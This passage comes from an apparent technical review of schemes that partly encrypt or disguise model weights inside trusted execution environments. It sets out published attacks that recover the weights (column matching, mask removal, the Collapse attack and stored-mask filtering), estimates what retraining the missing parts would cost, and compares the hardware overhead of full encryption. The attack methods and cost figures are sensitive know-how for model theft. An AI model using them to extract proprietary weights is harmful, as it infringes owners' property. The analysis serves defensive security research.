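Each disguised column has one obvious match, which reveals the shuffle. The adversary can then shrink (0, 6, 8) to the length of its public counterpart, which gives (0, 2.95, 3.94). This is very close to the private column and points in exactly the same direction, including any change in direction from fine-tuning.

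### ArrowMatch

In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) based an attack called ArrowMatch on this idea. Matching is easier in real models than in the example, because arrows in hundreds of dimensions are usually almost at right angles to one another. Across three models, the cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) between a fine-tuned column and its public original averaged 0.0006, compared with 0.80 for the next closest public column.

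The attacker has the public base model and a labelled dataset less than 1 per cent the size of the training set. The attacker matches the columns, estimates their lengths, and then fine-tunes the result. Wang and colleagues tested five schemes: SOTER and ShadowNet, which had already failed Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, and three newer ones. Of the newer schemes, TransLinkGuard shuffles columns, Tempo shuffles and rescales them, and TSQP trains the private model to differ from its public base before rescaling it.

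The attacked models were ViT-Base, which classifies images, and three language models fine-tuned to classify text, the largest with 1.5 billion weights. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the recovered share was at least 0.75 for every scheme. TSQP had the lowest single result, but its training can move the model only a limited distance from its base before accuracy drops.

The schemes had looked safe because earlier papers tested an attacker who fine-tuned the disguised weights without first undoing the disguise. When Wang and colleagues repeated that attack, the copies were on average only 0.64 times as accurate as the black-box ones. Like the fine-tuning test of Deep-Lock, this result showed only that scrambled weights are a poor starting point for training.

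### ArrowCloak

Wang and colleagues proposed a remedy, ArrowCloak, which changes the directions as well. It replaces each column w with

w′ = pw + qv,

and then shuffles the columns. The scale p and the amount q differ from column to column, but the secret mask v is the same for all the columns in a matrix. The TEE therefore has to compute Xv only once, after which it can subtract the right multiple from each output column. For a matrix with n columns, this takes roughly 1/n of the work of computing XW.

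The table compares ArrowMatch's results against TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak. SST-2 is the film-review task.

| | ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | BERT-Base, SST-2 | GPT2-Base, SST-2 | GPT2-XL, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box accuracy | 44.08% | 55.28% | 48.85% | 66.97% |
| White-box accuracy | 92.76% | 91.86% | 91.28% | 94.95% |
| Copy, TransLinkGuard | 89.89% | 91.74% | 90.14% | 94.95% |
| Copy, ArrowCloak | 55.23% | 73.51% | 52.87% | 60.21% |
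| Recovered share, TransLinkGuard | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Recovered share, ArrowCloak | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.09 | −0.24 |

Wang and colleagues report that copies of models protected by ArrowCloak were on average 1.10 times as accurate as black-box copies, which they describe as very close to ideal protection. Across all 12 cases, the attacker regained an average of about 9% of the possible advantage, but that average includes negative values, and in the BERT case the attacker regained half.

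They also argued that recovering the weights is as hard as Learning with Errors (LWE), a standard problem in cryptography. The task is to solve a set of linear equations with small random errors added, in arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number.

### How the shared mask gave ArrowCloak away

In August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* described an attack that breaks ArrowCloak without any queries or training data. ArrowCloak is vulnerable because every column in a matrix contains some multiple of the same vector v, and standard matrix software can find a direction shared by hundreds of columns. In three models, the attack's estimate of v was within 0.032 degrees of the true direction in every layer.

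The attack, ArrowRevelio, removes that direction from both the disguised and the public weights. Most columns in BERT-base have 768 numbers, so this leaves 767 dimensions in which to match columns as before. The attack then estimates how much of the mask each column contains and subtracts it.

| | Columns matched correctly | Victim's score | Rebuilt model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% |
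| BERT-base, SST-2 | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% |
| ViT, Kvasir-SEG | 99.92% | 89.61% | 87.58% |

The scores are accuracies except for Kvasir-SEG, a set of medical images in which the model outlines polyps. That score measures how well the outlined areas overlap with the correct ones. ArrowRevelio also matched essentially all the columns in two fine-tuned versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, although the rebuilt models' pictures differed in fine detail. The attack on BERT-base took about 12 seconds.

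The LWE argument failed for separate reasons. Showing that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as LWE requires proving that a method for breaking ArrowCloak would also solve LWE. Wang and colleagues instead rewrote ArrowCloak's equations in a form that resembles LWE. This doesn't prove the equations are hard to solve, because easy problems can take the same form. For example, ordinary least-squares regression can often solve equations of this form when they lack wrap-around arithmetic. The rewriting also contains a scaling error, and it treats the fine-tuning changes as independent random errors even though they depend on the same weights as the rest of the equation. Even on a model built so that its fine-tuning changes followed the bell-shaped distribution the argument requires, ArrowRevelio matched 99.9 per cent of the columns.

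A designer could add more mask directions, but each one adds to the TEE's work. The researchers measured the effect on BERT-base, using the share of film reviews on which the rebuilt model and the victim model gave the same answer.

| Mask directions | 1 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with victim | 99.54% | 95.53% | 90.02% | 74.43% | 48.05% |
| TEE's correction work, relative to multiplying all the matrices itself | 0.2% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 100% |

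With 512 directions, the rebuilt model performs no better than guessing, but the TEE might as well run the whole model. With fewer directions, the mask hides only the fine-tuning changes that lie along them, and the attack substitutes the public model's values there. The rebuilt models were not fine-tuned afterwards, so an attacker with some labelled data could probably improve them.

### Collapse and the extended scheme

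Zhou and colleagues (September 2026) asked how strong a combination of existing disguises could be. They examined seven schemes, including ArrowCloak, TSQP, NNSplitter and Magnitude, and found that four operations account for the way all of them change a weight matrix. However a designer combines these operations, the result has the form

W′ = (W + S + L) D Π.

S changes a few weights, L is a mask built from a few directions, D rescales the columns and Π shuffles them. An attack on this general form therefore threatens every scheme in the family. Column directions survive all four operations well enough to be useful to an attacker. D and Π do not affect them, S changes few of the numbers in each column, and L leaves most dimensions untouched.

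Their attack, Collapse, exploits the regular key changes that several schemes use as a precaution. Each change gives the attacker another disguised version of the same matrix. By comparing four or more versions, the attacker can work out which parts belong to L and remove them. The attacker then matches the columns with the public model and fine-tunes on at most 1 per cent of the task data. Changing keys more often can therefore make the weights easier to recover.

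Zhou and colleagues tested ViT-Base on CIFAR-100, and BERT-Base and two Qwen2.5 language models on three text classification tasks. Against all four operations combined, the copies averaged 89.97 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.51 for the black-box copies and 91.11 for the white-box ones. The recovered share was 0.96. On SST-2, the copy of the largest model, which has 1.54 billion weights, reached 94.86 per cent, compared with 69.53 for the black-box copy and 96.68 for the white-box one. Each result comes from a single run, but the pattern is the same in every case.

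They then extended the family with an operation that makes each exposed column a mixture of two private ones. A similar operation mixes the rows, and the TEE changes the input to match. Against Collapse, the extended family reduced the copies' accuracy to an average of 62.23 per cent across nine of the ten combinations, almost exactly the black-box average.

That average overstates the protection. The smaller Qwen model's copy reached 66.94 per cent on SST-2, compared with 51.17 for the black-box copy, a recovered share of 0.37. But the ViT copy offset that gain by falling 15 points below its black-box baseline. If negative shares count as zero, the average recovered share is about 0.1, though random variation between runs could explain some of that.

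A larger problem is that Collapse matches individual columns, and the new scheme mixes columns together. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tried an attack adapted to the mixing, and they do not claim that the scheme is secure in general. ArrowCloak was in much the same position in 2025, when its main test was an attack it had been designed to stop. The extended scheme still mixes only two columns at a time to keep the TEE's work small, and an adapted attack could look for those pairs.

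### Masks mixed from a small stock

These schemes often mask the data passing through the model as well as disguising its weights. Saini and colleagues (February 2026) attacked a shortcut, also found in SLIP's overhead estimate, that makes each data mask from a few stored ones. They simulated a system like TransLinkGuard, in which the TEE masks a layer's input, shuffles it and sends it to the graphics processor.

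Stored masks are a tempting shortcut because fresh masks were 37 to 55 times slower in the settings tested. On Llama 3 8B, a user would wait 187 seconds for the first token with fresh masks, compared with 3.61 seconds with stored ones.

With ten stored masks, every mask the TEE makes lies in the same ten-dimensional subspace of the layer's 14,336 dimensions. An adversary who has seen enough masks to identify this subspace can filter it out of everything the TEE sends. The adversary can then work out the shuffle by tracking where known inputs come out. In the tests, the attack always failed with fewer than ten samples and always succeeded with ten or more.

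This adversary has to feed chosen inputs to the TEE, while an adversary using ArrowRevelio or Collapse only has to use the device normally and record what it exposes. But this attack recovers the model exactly. The rebuilt Llama 3 8B solved 82.34 per cent of the school maths problems in GSM8K, the same as the original. It also ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18, because it no longer needed the TEE.

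Recovering one layer's shuffle on a single processor thread would take about 101 minutes for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model considered. Attack time grows only in proportion to the number of stored masks, and a TEE with 128 MB of memory can hold at most about 56 per layer of Llama 3 8B. Mixing a random subset of the masks each time also fails to stop the attack, because the masks still lie in the same directions.

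The same shortcut undermines a check that the processor's outputs are correct. SOTER and TSQP mix hidden test inputs with the real data and compare the processor's outputs for them with known results. Because the tests come from ten stored inputs, an adversary can learn to recognise them, return the correct results for them and tamper with everything else.

### TaylorMLP and formal definitions of security

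TaylorMLP (2024) disguises weights without a TEE by replacing part of each feed-forward layer with a Taylor series, which approximates a smooth function by a sum of powers of its input. Users receive the coefficients of the series instead of the weights. Anyone can run the released model, but typically up to eight times more slowly than the original, so that customers still have a reason to pay for the real weights.

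Such coefficients can give weights away. In a simplified case, a neuron with input weight w and output weight u computes u f(wx), where f is a public function. Its first few coefficients around zero are

u f(0), u w f′(0) and u w² f″(0) ÷ 2.

If the derivatives are not zero, dividing the last derivative by the one before it gives w, which can then be used to find u. Recovery is less direct for TaylorMLP because it works with whole matrices, but Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* an attack that extracted the original parameters from a single release.

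The same paper proposes formal definitions of what a release should prevent. Each definition is a game in which the adversary receives the released weights:

- **Weight recovery:** the adversary wins by producing weights within a small distance of the originals.
- **Efficient inference:** the adversary wins by computing the released model's answer to an input with less work than the released model needs.
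- **Indistinguishability:** the adversary also receives two sets of original weights trained on the same data, and wins by telling which set the release came from.

A scheme is secure under one of these definitions if no efficient adversary has more than a negligible advantage. In the indistinguishability game, the advantage is 2 × |probability of winning − ½|, so random guessing has an advantage of 0.

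Yang and colleagues prove that a scheme secure under either of the last two definitions also prevents weight recovery. An adversary who recovered the weights could win the efficiency game by running them, or the other game by comparing them with the two candidates. The efficiency proof assumes that recovering the weights and running them once takes much less work than one run of the slow model. This assumption is a poor model of theft, because a thief can recover the weights once and then run them indefinitely.

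None of these definitions suits partial encryption well. Yang and colleagues describe weight recovery as too weak to model real security. A thief could lose the weight-recovery game despite having a perfect copy, if its neurons were in a different order. Indistinguishability is too strict, since an attacker could use any readable weights to identify the model the release came from. Shuffling and rescaling every column would not prevent this, because the columns' directions would still identify the model.

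Zhou and colleagues turn their five-point accuracy rule into a game that limits how many disguised versions and labelled examples the attacker gets. This definition is closer to what an owner cares about, but it has no black-box baseline, so a model that is easy to distil would count as insecure even if every weight were hidden. Rizomiliotis and colleagues avoid this problem in their definition by subtracting the accuracy of an attacker who sees no weights.

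### What a disguise has to preserve

Standard encryption only has to make data unreadable without the key, since the chip decrypts the weights before using them. It rests on hard problems that cryptographers have studied for decades, which gives designers a reasonable basis for estimating how much work an attack would take. A disguise O also has to let the TEE recover the right answer from the processor's result:

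R(X · O(W)) = XW,

where the recovery step R must take much less work than computing XW.

That requirement rules out the strongest mask. Adding an independent random number to every weight could hide W completely, but the TEE would have to compute the mask's effect on X, which takes as much work as XW itself. Designers therefore use masks with a pattern that reduces this work, and attackers look for that pattern. A small secret is not necessarily weak, since a 128-bit AES key can protect a very large file. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, and its security can rest on LWE, but it is far slower.

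The attacks also differ in what the adversary needs besides the disguised weights.

| Attack | Public base model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| ArrowMatch | Needed | Labelled data, under 1% of the training set |
| ArrowRevelio, on ArrowCloak | Needed | None |
| Collapse | Needed | Labelled data, up to 1%, and at least four disguised versions if the scheme uses a low-rank mask |
| Attack on precomputed masks | Not needed | Chosen inputs to the TEE |
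| Attack on TaylorMLP | Not needed | None |

The attack needs the public model that the owner fine-tuned to make the victim. When ArrowRevelio used an independently trained GPT-2 instead, the attack matched only 0.09 per cent of the columns, and the rebuilt model scored 51.83 per cent on SST-2, close to guessing. Wang and colleagues accept that simple disguises may be good enough for a model trained from scratch in secret. But an adversary could save the disguised weights and match their columns later if a base model became available.

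## What it costs to retrain a language model with missing parts

Most attacks on partial encryption have used very little text to recover the missing weights. SOLID's attack on Llama2-70B, for example, used roughly 0.001 per cent as much text as Meta used to train the model. Developers who shrink language models also remove parts and retrain what is left, but they use more than a thousand times as much text as these attacks. In some cases they have kept nearly all of a model's ability by retraining on less than 1 per cent of the original number of tokens. However, they remove the parts a model needs least, while a defender hides the parts it needs most.

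### Shrinking a model and retraining it

Depth pruning removes whole layers, while width pruning makes layers narrower, for instance by removing neurons. The smaller model then usually learns from the original by distillation.

Early studies found that language models can lose many layers and still do well on multiple-choice tests. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports that *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) and similar work removed 20 to 25 per cent of the layers while keeping over 80 per cent of the accuracy. Removing layers harmed writing more. In *ShortGPT* (2024), removing 27 per cent of Llama2-7B lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, only from 45.4 to 44.0 per cent, but its score for summarising news articles fell from 19.4 to 0.7. Putting small new modules in the gaps and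 retraining raised the summarising score only to 4.9.

Later projects retrained on more data. Nvidia's Minitron project cut a 15-billion-parameter model to 8 billion parameters and retrained it on 94 billion tokens, 1.2 per cent of the 8 trillion used for the original, according to *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024). In *Puzzle* (2024), Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues cut Llama 3.1 70B to 51 billion parameters. They trained versions of each layer's attention and feed-forward parts that needed less computation to imitate the originals, chose the best combination for a target speed, and retrained the whole model on 45 billion tokens.

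The same approach works on more recent designs. In *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*, Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues (2026) reduced a mixture-of-experts model from 120.7 billion parameters to 75.3 billion in three rounds. The first two rounds narrowed the experts, and the third used fewer of them per token. Together, the rounds took 120 billion tokens of retraining, and further training on longer texts followed. *Nemotron Elastic* (2025) reports making a family of models from one 12-billion-parameter parent with 110 billion tokens, 360 times fewer than training the family from scratch.

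The table shows how much of the original score three shrunken models kept. The Llama models originally trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

| | Llama 3.1 70B | Nemotron-3-Super | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was removed | Parts of many layers | Width of the experts, mainly | 16 of 32 layers |
| Parameters left | 51 billion | 75.3 billion | About 4.5 billion |
| Main retraining | 45 billion tokens | 120 billion tokens | 94 billion tokens |
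| Share of 15 trillion tokens | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Knowledge questions | 98% | 98% | – |
| Mathematics | 99% | 97% | 49% |
| Code | 97% | 99% | 34% |

The first two columns mainly show that careful pruning does little harm, and show less about how much retraining can repair. The pruned Llama 70B already scored 78.4 per cent on MMLU before the 45-billion-token retraining run, compared with 81.7 for the original, and scored 80.2 afterwards. By contrast, a thief facing a good partial-encryption scheme starts with a model that does not work at all.

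### Recovery from a model that only guesses

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide a closer comparison in *Small LLMs*. They removed 16 consecutive layers from Llama 3.1 8B, which cut its average score on eight tests of common sense and basic science from 74.0 per cent to 35.4 per cent, where guessing gets about 34. They then retrained it on ordinary web text. They also trained a network of the same reduced size on the same text, starting from random weights. This second network provides a black-box baseline for an adversary with no public base model. The recovered shares are calculated from their averages, with the original model's 74.0 per cent as the white-box score.

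| Retraining tokens | 10 billion | 30 billion | 250 billion | 500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of original tokens | 0.07% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| Starting from 16 Llama layers | 61.9% | 64.1% | 68.0% | 69.2% |
| Starting from random numbers | 49.8% | 55.5% | 66.0% | 67.3% |
| Recovered share | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Training on ten billion tokens raised the model's score from chance level to 84 per cent of the original's. The surviving layers helped most when training used fewer tokens. With more tokens, the randomly initialised network caught up, so the recovered share fell even though the copy kept improving.

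The same study provides some of the best evidence against the removal test. Xu and colleagues narrowed the layers of a model they had trained on 200 billion tokens, which removed nearly half its weights. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 9 to 36,762, whereas removing half the layers instead raised it only to 364. Yet after 50 billion tokens of retraining, the narrower model recovered more of the original's average score of 68.6 per cent, reaching 66.3 while the shallower one reached 64.4.

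How much of the model survives also matters. When only two of the 32 layers remained, retraining from them gave 48.1 per cent, no better than the 48.3 per cent from starting with random weights. But narrowing every layer to reach the same small size gave an advantage of 5.1 points over a random start. Sheared LLaMA, an earlier method that learns which parts to drop while the model trains, still led a random start by at least 2.6 points after 500 billion tokens.

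### Mathematics and code are harder to regain

Those eight tests require a model to choose an answer, not to work through a problem. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from several models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and retrained them on a single graphics card. Llama 3.1 8B regained about 90 per cent of its original score on multiple-choice tests but only 63 per cent on tests where it had to write mathematics, code or summaries.

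They then gave the pruned models a better chance to recover by training every weight on worked answers to GSM8K's training problems. Llama's score on new problems from the same set rose from 0.9 to 51.5 per cent, compared with 79.3 for the original model. Qwen 2.5 reached 65.2 per cent, compared with 89.4 originally, and Mistral 7B reached only 11.3, compared with 46.1. Part of the loss was in simple arithmetic. The models' average accuracy on sums with single-digit numbers fell from 72.5 to 29 per cent after pruning and recovered to 51.1.

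More training may not solve this. The 16-layer Llama in the first table scored only 23.9 per cent on GSM8K, even after about 94 billion tokens of distillation and some fine-tuning. That score probably overstates the permanent damage, because the public version lacked the developers' later training on mathematics and code. The developers reported much stronger results after that training, and a thief could add something similar.

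Small repairs may restore the look of a model's answers before their accuracy. In *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), an AI agent removed layers from a small model and repaired at most 131,072 weights. The repaired model's answers to differential equations looked much like the original's, but only 70 to 76 per cent were correct, compared with 88 per cent for the original. A thief's copy could therefore seem convincing in casual use but be unreliable.

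The other two models in that table kept nearly all their ability in mathematics and coding, so removing parameters does not always destroy these abilities. Both models kept their overall sequence of layers and lost a smaller share of their parameters. Depth may matter more for problems that take several steps, but the comparisons do not separate the effect of depth from the effect of the share of parameters removed.

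Shrestha and colleagues also found that retraining Llama on its own answers to the questions in Alpaca restored 25.9 percentage points more of its multiple-choice performance than retraining it on the answers published with the dataset. SLIP's fine-tuning test used the published answers, so it probably understated what an adversary could recover.

### How far the comparison applies to theft

Pruning makes recovery look easier than it would be against a competent defender, because it removes the least important parts. Bercovich and colleagues' work on Llama 70B gives some idea of the difference. When they chose the replacement parts at random instead of by importance, the model reached 66.0 per cent on MMLU after 10 billion tokens of training, compared with 79.7 per cent for their usual selection. The same network with all its weights reset scored 23.4 per cent after the same training, slightly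 worse than guessing. Using that score as the black-box baseline, the recovered share is 0.73 for the random choice and 0.97 for the usual selection. A defender would try to do better than a random choice, so a thief might recover less.

Early layers are an obvious choice to encrypt. In tests that removed layers, the agents in *Scalpel and Brush* concluded that the first two must stay, and *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) found that removing shallow layers hurt Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B most. But the most damaging layer to remove varies. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that, in a 30-layer model with 135 million parameters, removing the second layer raised perplexity by 2,737 per cent and removing the twelfth raised it by 63,419 per cent.

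Older experiments reset layers and retrained them, which is closer to what a thief would do. *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) replaced each of BERT's 12 layers in turn with random numbers and fine-tuned the model on three language tasks. Performance hardly changed, except on a test of grammatical judgement when the first layer was reset. *Analyzing and Reducing the Performance Gap in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2023) found that resetting the first four layers of a multilingual model did lasting harm, particularly when the feed-forward weights were reset. Neither experiment retrained a large text-writing model on billions of tokens, which a test of SOLID would need.

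A thief can also fill in the missing layers with something better than random numbers. *All is Not Lost* (2025) studies training runs in which a computer fails and several layers are lost. It replaces them with a weighted average of the layers on either side. Missing first layers have a neighbour on only one side, so they need a different treatment, which is a small reason to hide them.

A thief also has the advantage of being able to put full-sized layers back, whereas a pruned model stays small and may never match the original. But developers can train the smaller model to match the original's probabilities and internal results, which a well-designed device would not reveal to a thief. In a 5-billion-token test on the smaller version of Llama 70B, matching both raised its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, from 8.67 to 8.87. Training it only to predict ordinary text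 lowered the score to 7.71. A thief who sees only the victim's written answers falls between these cases.

### A worked example

Training a language model takes about

computation = 6 × parameters × tokens,

measured in single additions or multiplications. Each weight takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when training works out how to correct it. For a 70-billion-parameter model and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

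6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

If a thief rebuilds the model at full size and retrains every weight, the model has as many parameters as the original, so retraining takes the same share of the original computation as of the original tokens. The last column assumes that each processor sustains 400 trillion operations per second and rents for $2 an hour.

| Tokens used | Operations | Share of original cost | Rental cost |
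|---|---|---|---|
| 15 billion (0.1%) | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 0.1% | $8,750 |
| 150 billion (1%) | 6.3 × 10²² | 1% | $87,500 |
| 450 billion (3%) | 1.89 × 10²³ | 3% | $262,500 |
| 15 trillion (100%) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 100% | $8.75 million |

If the thief also runs the victim model on every token to get its answers, that adds two operations per weight, or a third of the retraining cost. The thief would also have to pay for failed attempts. But the developer paid for failed attempts too, as well as staff and data, so the theft could cost an even smaller share of the developer's total spending.

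If the missing layers come first, training only their weights saves about a third of the computation. The thief still has to run the whole model and pass corrections back through all the other layers, which takes about four operations per weight instead of six. The thief saves much more if the replacements can be trained separately on the hidden layers' outputs, as in SOLID's SEM attack. For two layers with 1.7 billion weights, training on 15 billion tokens would take about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.002 per cent of the original computation. At the same prices, that would cost about $200.

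These are the costs of particular amounts of training, none of which guarantees a working copy. Bercovich and colleagues' results on Llama 70B suggest that 0.1 per cent can be ample when the missing parts matter little, but evidence from deeper cuts suggests that even 3 per cent may not fully restore performance.

### Protection as a cost to the thief

An attacker with enough data and computation could always train the whole model again, so whether a scheme is judged secure depends on how much of each the tester had. It is more useful to measure how much extra data and computation an attacker needs because of the encryption.

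Let C_R(q) be the cost of reaching a score q with the plaintext remainder, and C_B(q) the cost of reaching it with no weights from the victim. The ratio

C_B(q) ÷ C_R(q)

is the number of times more expensive theft would be if the owner encrypted everything. A ratio of 1 means that partial encryption protects as well as full encryption, and a ratio of 100 means that the readable weights have saved the thief 99 per cent of the cost.

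Readable weights can evidently stay useful far into retraining. In Xu and colleagues' results, a model that started from 16 Llama layers had an average score of 61.9 per cent after 10 billion tokens, while one that started from random weights had reached only 60.7 per cent after 50 billion. The random start therefore needed more than 5 times as many tokens to reach 61.9 per cent. It needed more than twice as many to reach 68.0 per cent, since the Llama start got there after 250 billion tokens and the random start had not done so after 500 billion. In a different experiment, *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) extended the training curves of two models, one built from Llama layers and one from random numbers. The curves met at about 950 billion tokens, which the paper considers an underestimate.

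Research on unlearning, which tries to remove an unwanted ability from a model, already treats robustness this way. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers suppressed an ability, damaged the weights with random noise, and then used distillation to restore the model's other abilities. More noise made the suppressed ability harder to relearn but also increased the compute needed for the repair, so a developer could choose how much compute to use for more protection.

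An owner can compare the cost of retraining with what the model is worth. If a licence costs $50,000 a year, a scheme that makes theft $200 more expensive offers little protection, while one that adds $250,000 may deter most customers from stealing the model. It would not deter a rival laboratory that would otherwise spend millions on its own model. The owner also needs a separate figure for each valuable ability, since a thief might regain a model's general knowledge cheaply but pay far more to regain its mathematical ability.

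Published attacks can only put an upper limit on these costs, which is the amount a successful attacker spent. A failed attack does not establish a minimum, because a better method might succeed on the same budget.

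## What partial encryption saves over encrypting everything

In SEAL's simulations of a graphics card, encrypting everything cut speed by about a third, and encrypting half cut it by about 6 per cent. Newer designs encrypt every weight and slow the model by a few per cent or less, so leaving some weights unencrypted saves very little time on hardware with a fast enough decryption engine. Partial encryption still saves a lot of time when the alternative is to run the whole model in a slow TEE or under homomorphic encryption.

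### When decryption slows a chip

Suppose a memory bus delivers B bytes per second and the chip's decryption engines can process E bytes per second. If the chip has to read S bytes and decrypt a fraction f of them, this takes

time = max(S ÷ B, fS ÷ E).

Encryption therefore adds no time as long as f is at most E/B, and reducing f below that threshold saves no more time. If f is larger, the encryption engines slow transfers on the bus.

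Zuo and colleagues simulated a GeForce GTX 480 with one encryption engine in each of its six memory controllers. Each engine handles 8 GB/s, so E is 48 GB/s. The bus carries 384 bits at a time, 3,696 million times per second, so B is about 177 GB/s. The threshold is 48 ÷ 177, or 27 per cent.

By this formula, encrypting 50 per cent of the weights should cut the speed almost in half. The measured loss was much smaller because convolution layers reuse each weight many times, which keeps the chip busy with arithmetic and leaves the bus partly idle. If the unprotected chip reads only D bytes per second on average, the threshold rises to E/D.

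With full encryption, the chip kept 62 to 70 per cent of its speed while reading everything through 48 GB/s of engines, so D, its normal reading rate, is about 69 to 77 GB/s, less than half of what the bus can carry. The threshold is therefore 62 to 70 per cent. Because SEAL fully encrypts the layers at both ends, its 50 per cent setting sends 55 to 61 per cent of data accesses through the engines, still below the threshold. Bursts of reading probably explain the small loss of speed that remains. Pooling layers, which shrink the grids and do little arithmetic, ran at 87 per cent of normal speed with half their data encrypted, compared with 95 per cent for convolution layers.

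### SEAL's two improvements

Across VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, full encryption cut instructions per cycle by 30 to 38 per cent and lengthened the time per image by 39 to 60 per cent. SEAL cut instructions per cycle by 5 to 7 per cent and lengthened the time per image by about as much. Encrypting less accounted for only part of this improvement.

The rest came from changing how the chip stores counters. In counter mode, which SECNEURON also uses, the engine can prepare the pad (the random-looking bits that decrypt the data) while the data is still on its way. This hides the engine's delay, but the chip also has to fetch the counters, which increased memory accesses by 31 to 35 per cent. SEAL stores each 8-byte counter alongside its 128 bytes of data, using an extra memory chip, so that both arrive together.

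Zuo and colleagues credit partial encryption with a speed gain of about 20 per cent over ordinary counter mode, and the new counter layout with a further 7 per cent. These are probably percentage points of the unprotected speed, because 66 + 20 + 7 gives 93, close to the final result. Partial encryption without any counters ran at about the same speed as SEAL. The new layout therefore mostly removes a slowdown that counters introduced, while still preventing identical data from always encrypting to the same result.

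### Why language models are more sensitive

A language model generating text for one user has much less slack. For every token, the chip reads all the active weights and does only about two operations with each (*LazyWeights*, 2026). A 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights, for example, has to read 140 GB per token (*Who Needs DRAM?*, 2026). Weights make up 90 to 99 per cent of the memory traffic in typical workloads, so the stricter threshold of E/B is the better guide.

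A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 14 GB. On a chip with SEAL's bus and encryption engines, it could generate at most 12.7 tokens per second without encryption. Encrypting all the weights lowers this limit to 3.4, and encrypting half lowers it to 6.9. SEAL's 50 per cent setting, which barely slows an image classifier, would therefore cut this model's maximum speed by nearly half.

Real software does not always use all the available bandwidth. The programs tested in *LazyWeights* used 40 to 64 per cent of it on one small Nvidia board, which would raise the threshold. Serving many users at once also helps, because one read of a weight can serve several of them. The benefit is smaller for mixture-of-experts models, where a larger batch uses more experts. *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (2026) profiled one such model, GPT-OSS-120B, on an Nvidia H100 and found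 that larger batches increased the amount of data read and that memory remained the bottleneck.

### Faster engines for full encryption

The bandwidth gap between bus and engine depends on how much chip area the designer gives to decryption. Zuo and colleagues considered more engines too expensive. Matching their bus would have taken 23 engines, which would occupy about 32 mm² if each were 1.4 mm², the size of one 8 GB/s engine they list.

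Newer estimates are far lower. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) calculates that an engine handling 22.4 GB/s needs about 0.04 mm² and 90 milliwatts in a 28-nanometre process. Eight of these engines would match the bandwidth of SEAL's bus and take up about 0.3 mm². These figures come from published benchmarks for AES circuits, not from a finished chip, but the engines would still be small if they needed ten times the estimated area.

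Tessera is a design for phones and other devices where the main processor and the AI accelerator share memory. It encrypts every weight and decrypts each 64-byte piece on its way into the accelerator. The pad used to decrypt a piece depends on the piece's address, so there are no counters to fetch. On three existing platforms, Naskar measured 4 to 17 nanoseconds to make a pad in software and 39 to 72 nanoseconds to fetch data from memory, so the pad should be ready before the data arrives. The projected speed is about 98.5 per cent of the memory's maximum. Starting decryption only after the data arrives would give 72 to 94 per cent. That comparison assumes each decryption blocks the next read, which a better engine could avoid.

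Nobody has built Tessera, and its speed model leaves out details such as competition for memory. Tessera also does not detect tampering. Its security analysis covers the weights but not the intermediate results that pass between layers. SEAL partly encrypts those results because they can reveal the weights.

*SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues) encrypts all data in external memory and also checks it for tampering. Most of the overhead it addresses comes from the checks, since an 8-byte code for every 64 bytes adds 12.5 per cent to memory traffic. SeDA combines these codes into one per layer, which can stay on the chip. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a negligible slowdown for an extended version of SeDA in simulations of a server chip and a phone chip. A scheme modelled on Intel's SGX slowed the same simulated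 chips by 21 to 22 per cent.

However, SeDA's method of saving engine area looks unsafe. It makes one pad with AES and derives the others by combining it with AES's internal round keys. Any two pads in a block then differ by one of at most 1,024 values under a 128-bit key, and the same values recur throughout memory. An adversary who learned them, perhaps from places where the data is mostly zeros, could use one known piece of a block to decrypt the rest. The pads are not independent of one another, even if each looks random, as the 2026 paper argues. The speed result doesn't depend on this shortcut, because the simulated server chip reads 20 GB/s and two standard pipelined AES engines at its 1 GHz clock speed could decrypt 32 GB/s.

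### Full encryption in shipped chips

The Neural-ART accelerator in STMicroelectronics' STM32N6 microcontrollers already decrypts weights as it reads them. According to STMicroelectronics' *ST Neural-ART NPU* documentation, this adds only three or four cycles of latency. Some operations run on the ordinary processor, which cannot decrypt weights, so the accelerator temporarily writes decrypted weights into working memory for them. It also leaves intermediate results unencrypted, so the weights are safest when the decrypted weights and intermediate results stay in on-chip memory.

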